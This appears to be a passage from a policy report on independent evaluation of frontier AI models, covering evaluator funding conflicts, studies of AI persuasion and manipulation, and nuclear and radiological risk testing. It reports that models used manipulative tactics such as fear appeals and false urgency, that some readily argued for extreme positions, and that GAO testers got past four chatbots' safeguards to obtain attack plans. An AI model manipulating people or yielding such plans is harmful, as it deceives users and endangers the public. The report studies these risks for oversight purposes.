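A client who pays can also bias the result. For example, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An unfavourable assessment could therefore put Accenture's fee and its business relationship with Anthropic at risk. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, and that it was paying because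 neither existed yet.

On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations published a letter that would arguably rule it out. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators that developers neither own nor govern and that have no other significant commercial business with them. Its other conditions include:

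- no payment that depends on the findings;
- several evaluators per company, across a range of risk areas, who are free to report where they disagree;
- a time-limited redaction process that protects only a short list of interests, such as security and customers' privacy;
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding;
- access equal to that of the company's own senior risk staff.

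Continued funding is probably the most valuable of these and the hardest to arrange. A contract can forbid payment by result, but nobody can force a disappointed client to renew. A pooled fund, a compulsory fee or a wide range of clients would help. SecureBio tests models for OpenAI, works with Anthropic and builds tests for the European regulator that oversees both companies, so it could cope with losing one client more easily than an evaluator that has only one. But this range of clients creates a different conflict of interest, since SecureBio may one day have to help the regulator judge a company that gives it access.

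Refusing payment doesn't remove the problem either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't, although METR takes no fee. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

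Gyges is right about the lack of authority, and contracts can't supply it. Evaluators seem to agree. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026) reports that those who spoke to TechCrunch wanted the terms settled, ideally in law, so they would know whether they were independent overseers or suppliers working on the companies' conditions. But the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check at all goes too far, because evaluators who depend on developers for access have published findings that embarrassed those developers, as SecureBio did in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

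In areas with few or no specialist evaluators, the larger danger is that clients choose what gets tested. An honest evaluator willing to report bad results still can't report on a risk nobody hired it to study. Developers have good reasons to commission tests for biological risks and cyberattacks, where a failure would bring lawsuits and new laws. They have weaker reasons to test whether their chatbot makes people dependent on it, since that dependence might also keep customers paying.

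Concentration of power is the extreme case, because the governments and developers likely to pay for tests are also the most likely to use AI to gain power. A government that meant to use AI to escape its courts wouldn't commission a test, and a developer would have to invite outsiders to examine how much control its own leaders could gain. A legislature or a court has more reason to commission one, but it would need its own budget and the legal authority to obtain the model.

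## Persuasion and manipulation

Of the five thinly covered areas, manipulation has had the most testing. Google DeepMind has run experiments on thousands of people, researchers have built automated benchmarks, and the European Commission is paying for new tests. This is enough evidence to check the four explanations against what testers found and who did the testing.

### What separates manipulation from persuasion

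Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence and reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the listener examines them. A chatbot that gives a smoker the true odds of lung cancer is using rational persuasion, while one that tells the smoker their children will stop loving them is manipulating, even if the smoker quits and lives longer.

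Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, therefore count two kinds of harm. Trying to manipulate someone is a harm because it bypasses the person's own judgement, and there is a further harm if the attempt works and leaves them worse off. The EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so the smoker's chatbot would probably be legal.

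Most manipulation is minor, so a safety framework needs to explain how it could lead to severe harm. The example OpenAI describes most fully is election interference, where someone uses a model to run an influence operation or another coordinated campaign against a democratic process. The model might write for thousands of fake accounts, each arguing with a different voter. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could also do damage without fake accounts, by making it favour one candidate in ordinary conversation.

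Fraud becomes severe when it happens at large scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model running a scam takes $5,000 from one target in every thousand. It would have to talk to 200 million people to steal $1 billion. A model that succeeded with one in a hundred would have to talk to only 20 million. Nearly everyone resists both models, so a test that measures the average shift in opinion could miss the difference between them.

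A model might also change people's beliefs permanently, for example by drawing them into an extremist movement. Testers can detect this only by contacting people again weeks later.

### How developers classify the risk

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a severe risk from 2023 and dropped it in April 2025, saying its harms fell outside the company's definition of severe harm. Manipulation returned in OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework defines three capability tiers each for cyber attack, CBRN weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model in each tier can do, but it has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release. Without tiers, a developer has no agreed point at which a test result should trigger new safeguards.

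By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for manipulation in September 2025. Google uses this term for the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines the level as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that would reasonably be expected to lead to severe harm.

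*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives Google's reasoning, which is that as models get better at natural conversation, the company needs to know how those conversations affect people. Google had also told a reporter that its new tests would involve human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the manipulation threshold and adds lower warning levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. These levels apply to CBRN, automated AI research and misalignment, but not yet to manipulation. Google, too, calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. The two companies therefore agree that the science is young, but they disagree about whether to start testing anyway.

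The companies disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. OpenAI's definition centres on organised campaigns, which leave traces in a company's usage records. Google's threshold concerns someone who changes their mind while talking to the model, and such a conversation may look much like any other. Google can study that kind of influence with volunteers but would struggle to spot it by monitoring usage. Experiments with volunteers are not much use against organised campaigns, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't cover models that write material for influence campaigns.

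Companies also can't monitor every use of a model whose weights, the files needed to run it, have been published, because a propagandist can run it on private computers. The developer's last chance to act on test results is then before release. The EU AI Office appears to want both monitoring and pre-release testing. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories of the Code of Practice, it discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

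Other developers have sided with Google. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation alongside CBRN and cyber security. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of serious risk.

Google has expanded its own testing for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to the subject, compared with 12 for CBRN and 7 for cyber attack. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but Google would hardly write more about manipulation than about the other two if it thought the risk negligible. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyber attack and CBRN but none on manipulation, so Google seems to have put more work into measuring this danger than into testing defences against it.

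European rules may explain some of this interest, since the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. They are less likely to explain the assessment by Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese laboratory, which published it in July 2025, the same month the final Code came out.

### Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

The most thorough manipulation study so far is by Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: the United States (3,749 people), the UK (3,590) and India (2,762).

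Each participant first marked a view, such as how far they supported police use of live facial recognition, on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to persuade them. For about half of these people, the instruction listed particular manipulative tactics to use. For the others, it gave only the goal and prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing facts.

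Participants then marked their view again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or giving up part of a small cash bonus. The researchers had invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements involved, and told participants so at the end.

The table gives two of the outcomes as percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who initially disagreed with the side that the cards or Gemini favoured.

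| Outcome | Read cards | Gemini, given only a goal | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effect in finance, where the version told to manipulate multiplied the odds that someone would switch sides by 3.4 compared with the cards (95% interval 2.6 to 4.5). The figure was 2.1 for public policy and 1.4 for health. Gemini changed people's behaviour less than their beliefs. In public policy, 40% of people signed a petition after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 34% of those who read cards, but the difference in donations could have been due to chance.

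In health, unlike the other areas, Gemini did no better than the cards when it was given only a goal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics made the model dull and repetitive. The health cards, written as reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive.

Results also varied between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. A developer that tested a model only on Americans could therefore misjudge its effect elsewhere.

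To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model search the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Gemini used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given a goal but not told to manipulate.

The extra manipulation made little difference. Across the three subjects and four outcomes, the two versions of Gemini had significantly different effects in only 3 of 12 comparisons. Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

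A developer can count manipulative tactics automatically, without recruiting test participants, but the count does not reliably predict whether people will change their minds.

It is also unclear how much of the measured effect was due to manipulation. In finance and public policy, the version of Gemini told not to deceive did nearly as well as the manipulative one. Much of Gemini's advantage over the cards may have come from ordinary argument, or from a conversation holding people's attention better than a card does. Another group, talking to a model with no side to argue, would have helped separate these causes.

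Even the count of tactics is uncertain. The judging model was correct about 95% of the time on clear-cut examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set. When experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement with the judging model was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and their agreement with ordinary people was slightly below 0. If people can't agree on whether a reply is manipulative, a more accurate judging model won't remove the uncertainty.

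Ethics also limits what such a study can show. Researchers can't let a model persuade volunteers to give up their savings, so they offered stakes of a few dollars and recorded the answers immediately after the conversation. King writes that Google is looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs, and plans to add audio, images and video.

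### Experiments on political opinion

Researchers at UK AISI took part in an even larger experiment, on politics alone. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK, across 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. A model that combined the most effective methods moved opinion by nearly 16 points on a 100-point scale.

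A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, more than a third of the original shift in their beliefs remained. This is the best evidence so far on lasting changes of belief, although a month is short compared with the time between elections.

As Akbulut and colleagues note, the number of factual claims in the model's replies mattered most in this experiment, while personalisation, which many people had feared, had only small effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This persuasion was therefore less rational than it sounds, because a voter who changes their mind after reading twenty claims, several of them false, has been partly misled as well as informed.

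Opinions about candidates can be harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. In the United States, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shifts were much larger in Canada and Poland.

Both experiments paid people to take part in a political conversation, whereas a campaign has to find voters willing to have one. The results therefore show only how well a model can persuade people who are already listening. They are still precise, and they show that testers outside the leading developers can run good experiments on persuasion.

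### Tests that need no volunteers

FAR.AI uses a cheaper test that measures only whether a model will try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) compares two rounds of results. In August 2025, models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade almost every time on controversial or conspiratorial topics. They tried less often on plainly harmful topics, but even the model that tried least did so in about a quarter of cases.

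By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost stopped arguing for extreme positions on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro came from the developer with the most elaborate research on manipulation, but it complied with nearly every request to argue for such positions, and the testers didn't need any trick to get around its safeguards.

Google had received a more reassuring result from outside testers, whom it does not name. They gave an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and Google reports that few responses were overtly harmful. The two findings may be compatible, because FAR.AI's test counts a calm, well-written case for a dangerous belief as an attempt to persuade, while the software that sorted the responses for Google's testers might not have classed it as overtly harmful.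 The prompts probably differed too. Still, anyone who read only Google's report would have had a much more favourable picture of the model, which is a good reason to have outsiders run public tests.

A developer can lower a model's attempt rate by training it to refuse, which is worth doing, but the rate doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone got past the refusals.

*CogManip*, one of two June 2026 benchmarks that compare how readily models manipulate, puts 13 models through the same 1,000 scenarios, and an AI judge scores each conversation for 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored significantly higher for manipulation than the other nine. All four also scored above 1,420 on a leaderboard of general ability, which *CogManip* takes as a sign that stronger models may manipulate more. But GPT-5.4 had the second-highest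 general score among the models tested and was not one of the four, so how a developer trains a model may matter as much as the model's ability.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives a reason to distrust any such ranking. It tested models in settings involving product descriptions, jurors and triage decisions, and found that a model's rank in one did not carry over to the others. Manipulation rates also varied widely with the prompt's wording. The highest rates appeared only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, which is unusual in real products. The paper concludes that the behaviour it measured is unlikely to do substantial harm in the near term.

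That conclusion supports the low-risk view only for a few artificial tasks. The scoring relies on a known right answer, such as a product's true specifications, and political arguments rarely have one.

### How many people a good test needs

Experiments on people give the most direct evidence, but they need large samples. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is more persuasive than the previous one. It wants to detect a difference of 2 points on a 100-point scale, and participants' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard formula gives:

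people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 2² = 2,450

The evaluator therefore needs about 4,900 people to compare two models. Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many.

Google's routine test of Gemini 3 Pro was far smaller. Of its 610 participants, 189 read cards, which left at most 421 for each model. The test found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the same invented spread of answers, a test with groups of that size would reliably detect only a gap of about 5 points or more. This estimate is rough because Google compared odds instead of average scores, but its test could easily have missed a modest improvement, and several of those in a row would add up to a large one.

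The study could still support Google's decision. It was meant to check whether Gemini 3 Pro was near the threshold for severe harm, and Google concluded that it was not. But the section on manipulation doesn't give a number for the warning threshold, so outsiders can't work out how close the model came to it.

If each participant costs €10, comparing two models would cost €49,000, a small fraction of the price of the biology trial. But results from one subject or country don't carry over to another, so covering the same three subjects and three countries as Akbulut and colleagues would take 44,100 people and €441,000. The EU's manipulation contract is worth €400,000 a year if it runs for three years. One full round would therefore cost more than a year's funding, even without salaries, and developers release several leading models a year.

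An evaluator could save money by running an automated test on every model and recruiting volunteers only when the score changed, but a test that counted manipulative tactics could mislead the evaluator. Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro without being measurably more persuasive, so the test would have raised a false alarm. It could also miss a model that had become more persuasive by arguing better.

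### The signatories' discussion of scenarios

Testers would waste less money if they knew which situations mattered most. In March 2026, companies that had signed the Code of Practice discussed how to write realistic scenarios for harmful manipulation, which they would then use to guide their tests. They did so at a meeting of their task force with the European Commission, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The harm might come through a chatbot, an application, or AI-generated content that spreads widely.

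Research organisations presented methods for forecasting and evaluating risks. The participants also considered combining companies' forecasts of when models will reach dangerous capability levels into a single industry-wide forecast. They left the details of both subjects for later work.

The right test depends on the scenario. If the danger is a chatbot that persuades people in private, an evaluator needs volunteers to talk to it. If the danger is a flood of false articles, the evaluator needs to know how far they spread and who believes them, and a chat experiment would reveal little about either. To agree on scenarios, OpenAI and Google would therefore have to compare the different attacks they have in mind. Agreement would also help evaluators find clients, since one test could serve every company that had accepted the scenario. But eight months after the Code made manipulation a compulsory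 subject, the signatories were still working out what to test for.

### Why there is still no specialist

The low-risk view explains the lack of a specialist evaluator less well here than in any other area. If the risk were low, developers and governments would not study it, yet Google has run tests with more than 10,000 people, xAI and Shanghai AI Lab also assess the risk, and the Commission has paid outsiders to study it. OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion is the main evidence for the view. Current models may well fall short of severe harm, but Google had to run tests to find this for Gemini 3 Pro.

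The difficulty of measuring persuasion and manipulation only partly explains why no specialist evaluator exists. Experimenters can detect changes of opinion with some precision, and Google used such a result when it decided that Gemini 3 Pro was safe to release. But they can't turn a 5-point shift in opinion into a probability of a stolen election, or agree on which replies count as manipulation. These serious problems would make a specialist's work less conclusive, but not impossible. Biology evaluators faced a similar gap between a model's answers and a novice's success in the laboratory.

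The evidence better fits a lack of funders, which would leave sound methods with no standing organisation to use them. Google has released everything needed to repeat its experiments, so anyone with money for participants could run them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. No independent organisation seems to do so with each new release. UK AISI has the skills, but it is part of a government and chooses its subjects accordingly.

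Evaluators also need clients. FAR.AI and Apart Research began building manipulation tests once the AI Office wanted them, although a donor had to add money. Demand from developers is less visible. Google uses outside testers for manipulation but doesn't name them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have announced no embedded evaluator for it.

FAR.AI comes closest to being a specialist. It is independent and has repeated its own test on new models from three developers. But it published those results after the models went on sale, and the test measures models' willingness to persuade but doesn't measure their effect on people. GPT and Claude both improved between the two rounds, perhaps because OpenAI and Anthropic acted on the first round's results or because they were tightening their safeguards anyway. FAR.AI's contract work for the AI Office could give its results a clearer influence on decisions.

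## Nuclear and radiological risk

Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon requires the government's permission just to know which answers are correct, whereas anyone with money for volunteers could repeat Google's manipulation study. Governments therefore do most nuclear weapons evaluations of AI models, and they publish almost nothing about them.

### Nuclear weapons and radiological devices

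A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atoms and can destroy a city. A radiological device, such as a dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would probably kill few people, but it could make part of a city unusable for years.

| | Nuclear weapon | Radiological device |
|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle for an attacker | Fissile material, which states guard closely, and a large engineering effort | Radioactive material, which hospitals and industry hold under licence |
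| Likely harm | Very large numbers of deaths | Contamination, panic and economic loss |
| Secrecy | US law makes most design knowledge secret | Much of the science is public, but security arrangements are sensitive |

Some work on AI and nuclear weapons covers how governments that already have the weapons might use AI, which is a separate danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who mostly discussed AI in the systems that command nuclear forces. The federation's own list of policy options after the meeting includes a dedicated testing regime for those systems. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a test of how models answer questions on nuclear policy, built with a Washington think tank. Neither kind of test would show whether a chatbot could help a terrorist.

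The meeting found that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations, and that policymakers often don't understand the models well enough to write precise rules. This lack of shared knowledge probably affects misuse testing too.

### OpenAI's reasons for not tracking the risk

OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological misuse as a subject for research, so it doesn't commit to testing for it before each release. In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI argues that building a working nuclear weapon takes a great deal of classified information and expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. It concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", and plans to keep working on threat models and to consult national security bodies.

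This is a reasonable position on nuclear weapons, but only the physical obstacles suggest that the risk is low. The secrecy is a reason to think OpenAI can't tell how much a model would help someone overcome the remaining obstacles. The physical obstacles also mainly stop small groups. A government with a secret weapons programme may already have the material and the engineers, and a model that saved it a year would matter a great deal.

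OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover radiological devices, which require neither fissile material nor knowledge of nuclear weapon design. OpenAI may think they fall below its own threshold for severe harm, but contaminating a business district could easily exceed the far lower $1 billion threshold in California's law.

The 2026 framework's capability tiers for CBRN also barely cover nuclear or radiological capabilities. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating "known biological or chemical threats". Equally good help with a radiological device would not fit that wording. Tier 3 mentions novel threats more generally, but its examples are biological.

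OpenAI's 2025 framework is more specific about the company's concerns. OpenAI asks whether a model could enable someone to create a radiological threat, or could significantly speed up secret work on a nuclear one. If so, it would consider stronger safeguards in consultation with the US government. It also promised to publish summaries of its findings in research areas "where feasible", though publishing nuclear and radiological findings may seldom be feasible.

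### What US law allows a private evaluator to do

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret called Restricted Data, and its 1954 replacement kept a revised version. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy, except for information the government has declassified. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out, whereas most American secrets become secret when an official classifies them.

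The government has tried to enforce this rule against people who had no access to secrets. In 1979 it won a temporary court order barring the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

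The Act makes every stage of an evaluation difficult. An evaluator needs staff with security clearances and a building approved for storing secrets to hold a reliable answer key. The questions may also be secret, because a good question can reveal which technical problems matter most. Publishing a detailed score is risky because reporting that a model's answer was correct confirms the answer.

A model might also combine public facts into something the government considers Restricted Data. An evaluator without clearance would not be able to tell, and could end up storing a weapons secret on an ordinary laptop. It is unclear how the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies to machine-generated text, and a small non-profit would not want to risk being the first case to settle the question.

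However, a private organization could legally specialize in nuclear evaluations. Private contractors run the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and other companies can hold Restricted Data if the government clears them. But the government would decide what a private evaluator could read and publish, so the evaluator would be more independent of AI developers than of the state.

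### The government's tests of Claude

The best-documented testing of an AI model for nuclear risk is by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Anthropic became the first leading developer to work with the NNSA and the national laboratories to evaluate its models. An NNSA official told Axios that there was a national security need to test for both nuclear and radiological risks (*Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

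NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and benign. The NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts that Anthropic generated from the NNSA's examples. The NNSA then checked the results against the expected labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged no benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

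These figures also show what the test was made of. There were no false alarms, so every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning:

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

Only about a quarter of the prompts were benign. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were benign, and a classifier could get all 80 right by luck even if its true false-alarm rate was as high as 3.7%. Real traffic has a very different mix. If 10 of every 10,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were concerning, a classifier with that false-alarm rate would flag about 370 harmless conversations along with nine or ten concerning ones.

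The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic began running it on part of Claude's traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which were cleared by a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red team, who didn't know it was running. That is better evidence than the artificial prompts provided, although the red team was writing deliberately alarming requests and a careful attacker would disguise theirs.

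None of these numbers measures how much Claude could help someone build a weapon, because they all describe a safeguard. Anthropic's account doesn't include the NNSA red team's findings on that question.

The NNSA is also a prospective user of Claude. It had been working with Anthropic on ways to deploy the model safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). This gives it good reason to look for faults, since its own secrets would be at stake, but also a reason to stay on good terms with its supplier.

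### The interagency taskforce and other developers

In November 2024, the United States set up a wider testing programme, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which brings together agencies to test advanced models. NIST, the federal standards institute, listed radiological and nuclear security among the taskforce's subjects. The founding members came from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, according to Defense One (2024). The group included ten national laboratories, according to PNNL (2024), which is one of them.

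TRAINS gives the government a way to test other developers' models for nuclear risks, but there is little public information about whether the government has done so. Much of the known work between developers and national laboratories does not concern nuclear risk. The partnership OpenAI announced in 2024 with Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, was about laboratory biology. Scientists at several laboratories have also tried Claude on their own research problems, which tests how useful the model is to them. Anthropic offered to share its classifier method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but they are not required to use it.

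### Less publication in 2026

Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, reported in June that the administration had told the US government's AI testing centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The centre, which hosts TRAINS, was previously called CAISI and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

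By November, CAISSI had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also been reporting informally to a White House office, and critics feared this would let politics influence the findings. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused to give a non-profit key documents on its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit.

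New federal testing has concentrated on cyber security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to the highest-scoring models. These tests don't cover nuclear misuse.

However, the NNSA is getting better equipment. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million investment in three NNSA projects, one of which will help the agency build and test AI models for nuclear security. The other two cover wildfire alerts and software for radiological emergencies. The fund explains that limited infrastructure currently "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". Leading developers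 release several models a year, so if the NNSA needs many months to examine one, most customers may have stopped using it by the time the findings are ready.

### How the CBRN label hides the gap

Coverage of the four dangers in a system card's CBRN chapter can be uneven. In the contents list of Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the sections on chemical risks and on radiological and nuclear risks both begin on page 91. The biology section begins on page 92, fills the next 13 pages and includes ten separately headed tests. Another early Anthropic card also presents its conclusions under the full CBRN label.

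Anthropic has since changed the label. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls the chapter "CB evaluations" and sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only. The new label is more accurate, since readers are less likely to mistake a virology test for evidence about nuclear weapons. But the contents list no longer has a heading for nuclear or radiological risk. In 2025 a reader could at least see that Anthropic had something to report on the subject, whereas the new card's headings don't show whether the NNSA tested the model.

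The broad CBRN label also makes companies hard to compare. Readers can't tell from the length of the CBRN chapter in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, how much of the work concerned anything other than biology. A developer could run what most people would consider a thorough CBRN assessment without asking its model any questions about radioactive material.

### Whether government testing is enough

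There is a good argument that a private nuclear specialist would be unnecessary. The state already has the design secrets, weapons scientists and secure rooms, and it doesn't profit directly when a company releases a model. The argument is convincing on the central question of whether a model would help someone design a nuclear weapon. A private group would do this work worse without access to the secrets, and giving it access would create another place from which they could leak.

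But outsiders could answer several useful questions without nuclear secrets. They could check how well a model's refusals hold up under pressure, whether a classifier catches disguised requests, and whether the developer fixed what the NNSA told it to fix. The developer and its government partner run these checks now, and neither publishes enough for anyone else to judge the result.

An investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, shows that evaluators can test AI models for weapons risks and inform the public without giving attackers instructions. In spring 2026 its staff secretly tested whether Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini would produce plans for attacks with explosives or on the electricity grid. All four models resisted at some point, but the testers got past the safeguards and obtained a plan from each in under 12 hours. Outside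 experts judged that the plans would work, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The GAO published its findings but withheld the prompts, the recipes and which model produced each plan.

The GAO did not test for nuclear or radiological misuse, and its test was too small to rank the models because it tried only one of the two scenarios on each. All four companies replied that their products had improved since. Still, a similar report on radiological devices seems feasible. Even for nuclear weapons, the NNSA could name the models it had tested, give the dates and state whether the developer had changed a safeguard as a result, without helping anyone build a bomb.

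Developers outside the United States are a harder problem. If a Chinese or French company publishes a model's weights, the NNSA can download and test the model without the company's permission. But it can hardly send classified findings to a Chinese laboratory, and a classifier that monitors a company's own traffic doesn't help when people run the model on private computers. European regulators would have to rely on whatever the US government chose to share, or on French and British weapons expertise.

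The EU's CBRN consortium, which draws on Nemesys Insights for nuclear and radiological expertise, will probably have to write its nuclear questions from open sources, so they would be less probing than the NNSA's. One advantage is that the consortium could put the same questions to American, European and Chinese models. The public may not see how the models compare, because the European Commission plans to keep its tests private.

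Secrecy is a much weaker obstacle to testing AI models for radiological risk than for nuclear risk. The hardest facts to obtain about nuclear weapons concern their design and the production of fissile material, and a radiological device involves neither. The NNSA covers domestic radiological security in its public newsletter, *DNN Sentinel* (2026). Evaluators would have to protect their questions and avoid publishing anything useful to an attacker, but SecureBio, which is not part of a government, already does this for biology.

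### Two ways to involve outsiders

A radiological test could be modelled on one from chemistry. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, published DualChem, a set of 600 questions developed with CAISSI. The questions ask for chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model got roughly 67% right. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it.

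Scale knew how to build the tests and the government knew the risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale says it could do the same in any field the government cares about. But the government chose chemistry, so a radiological version would have to wait until officials asked for one. Scale's independence is also doubtful, because Meta, which trains its own AI models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

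Outside evaluators would need security clearances to assess nuclear weapons risk. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for cyber testing could be adapted for this purpose. Under that proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the government's classified tests. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

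Such a centre would still depend on the state, so it would not be fully independent. But it could catch errors that the NNSA had missed, and it would give a sceptical legislator someone else to ask. The main drawback is that another reviewer would slow a process that the Technology Modernization Fund already considers too slow.

### What keeps private evaluators out

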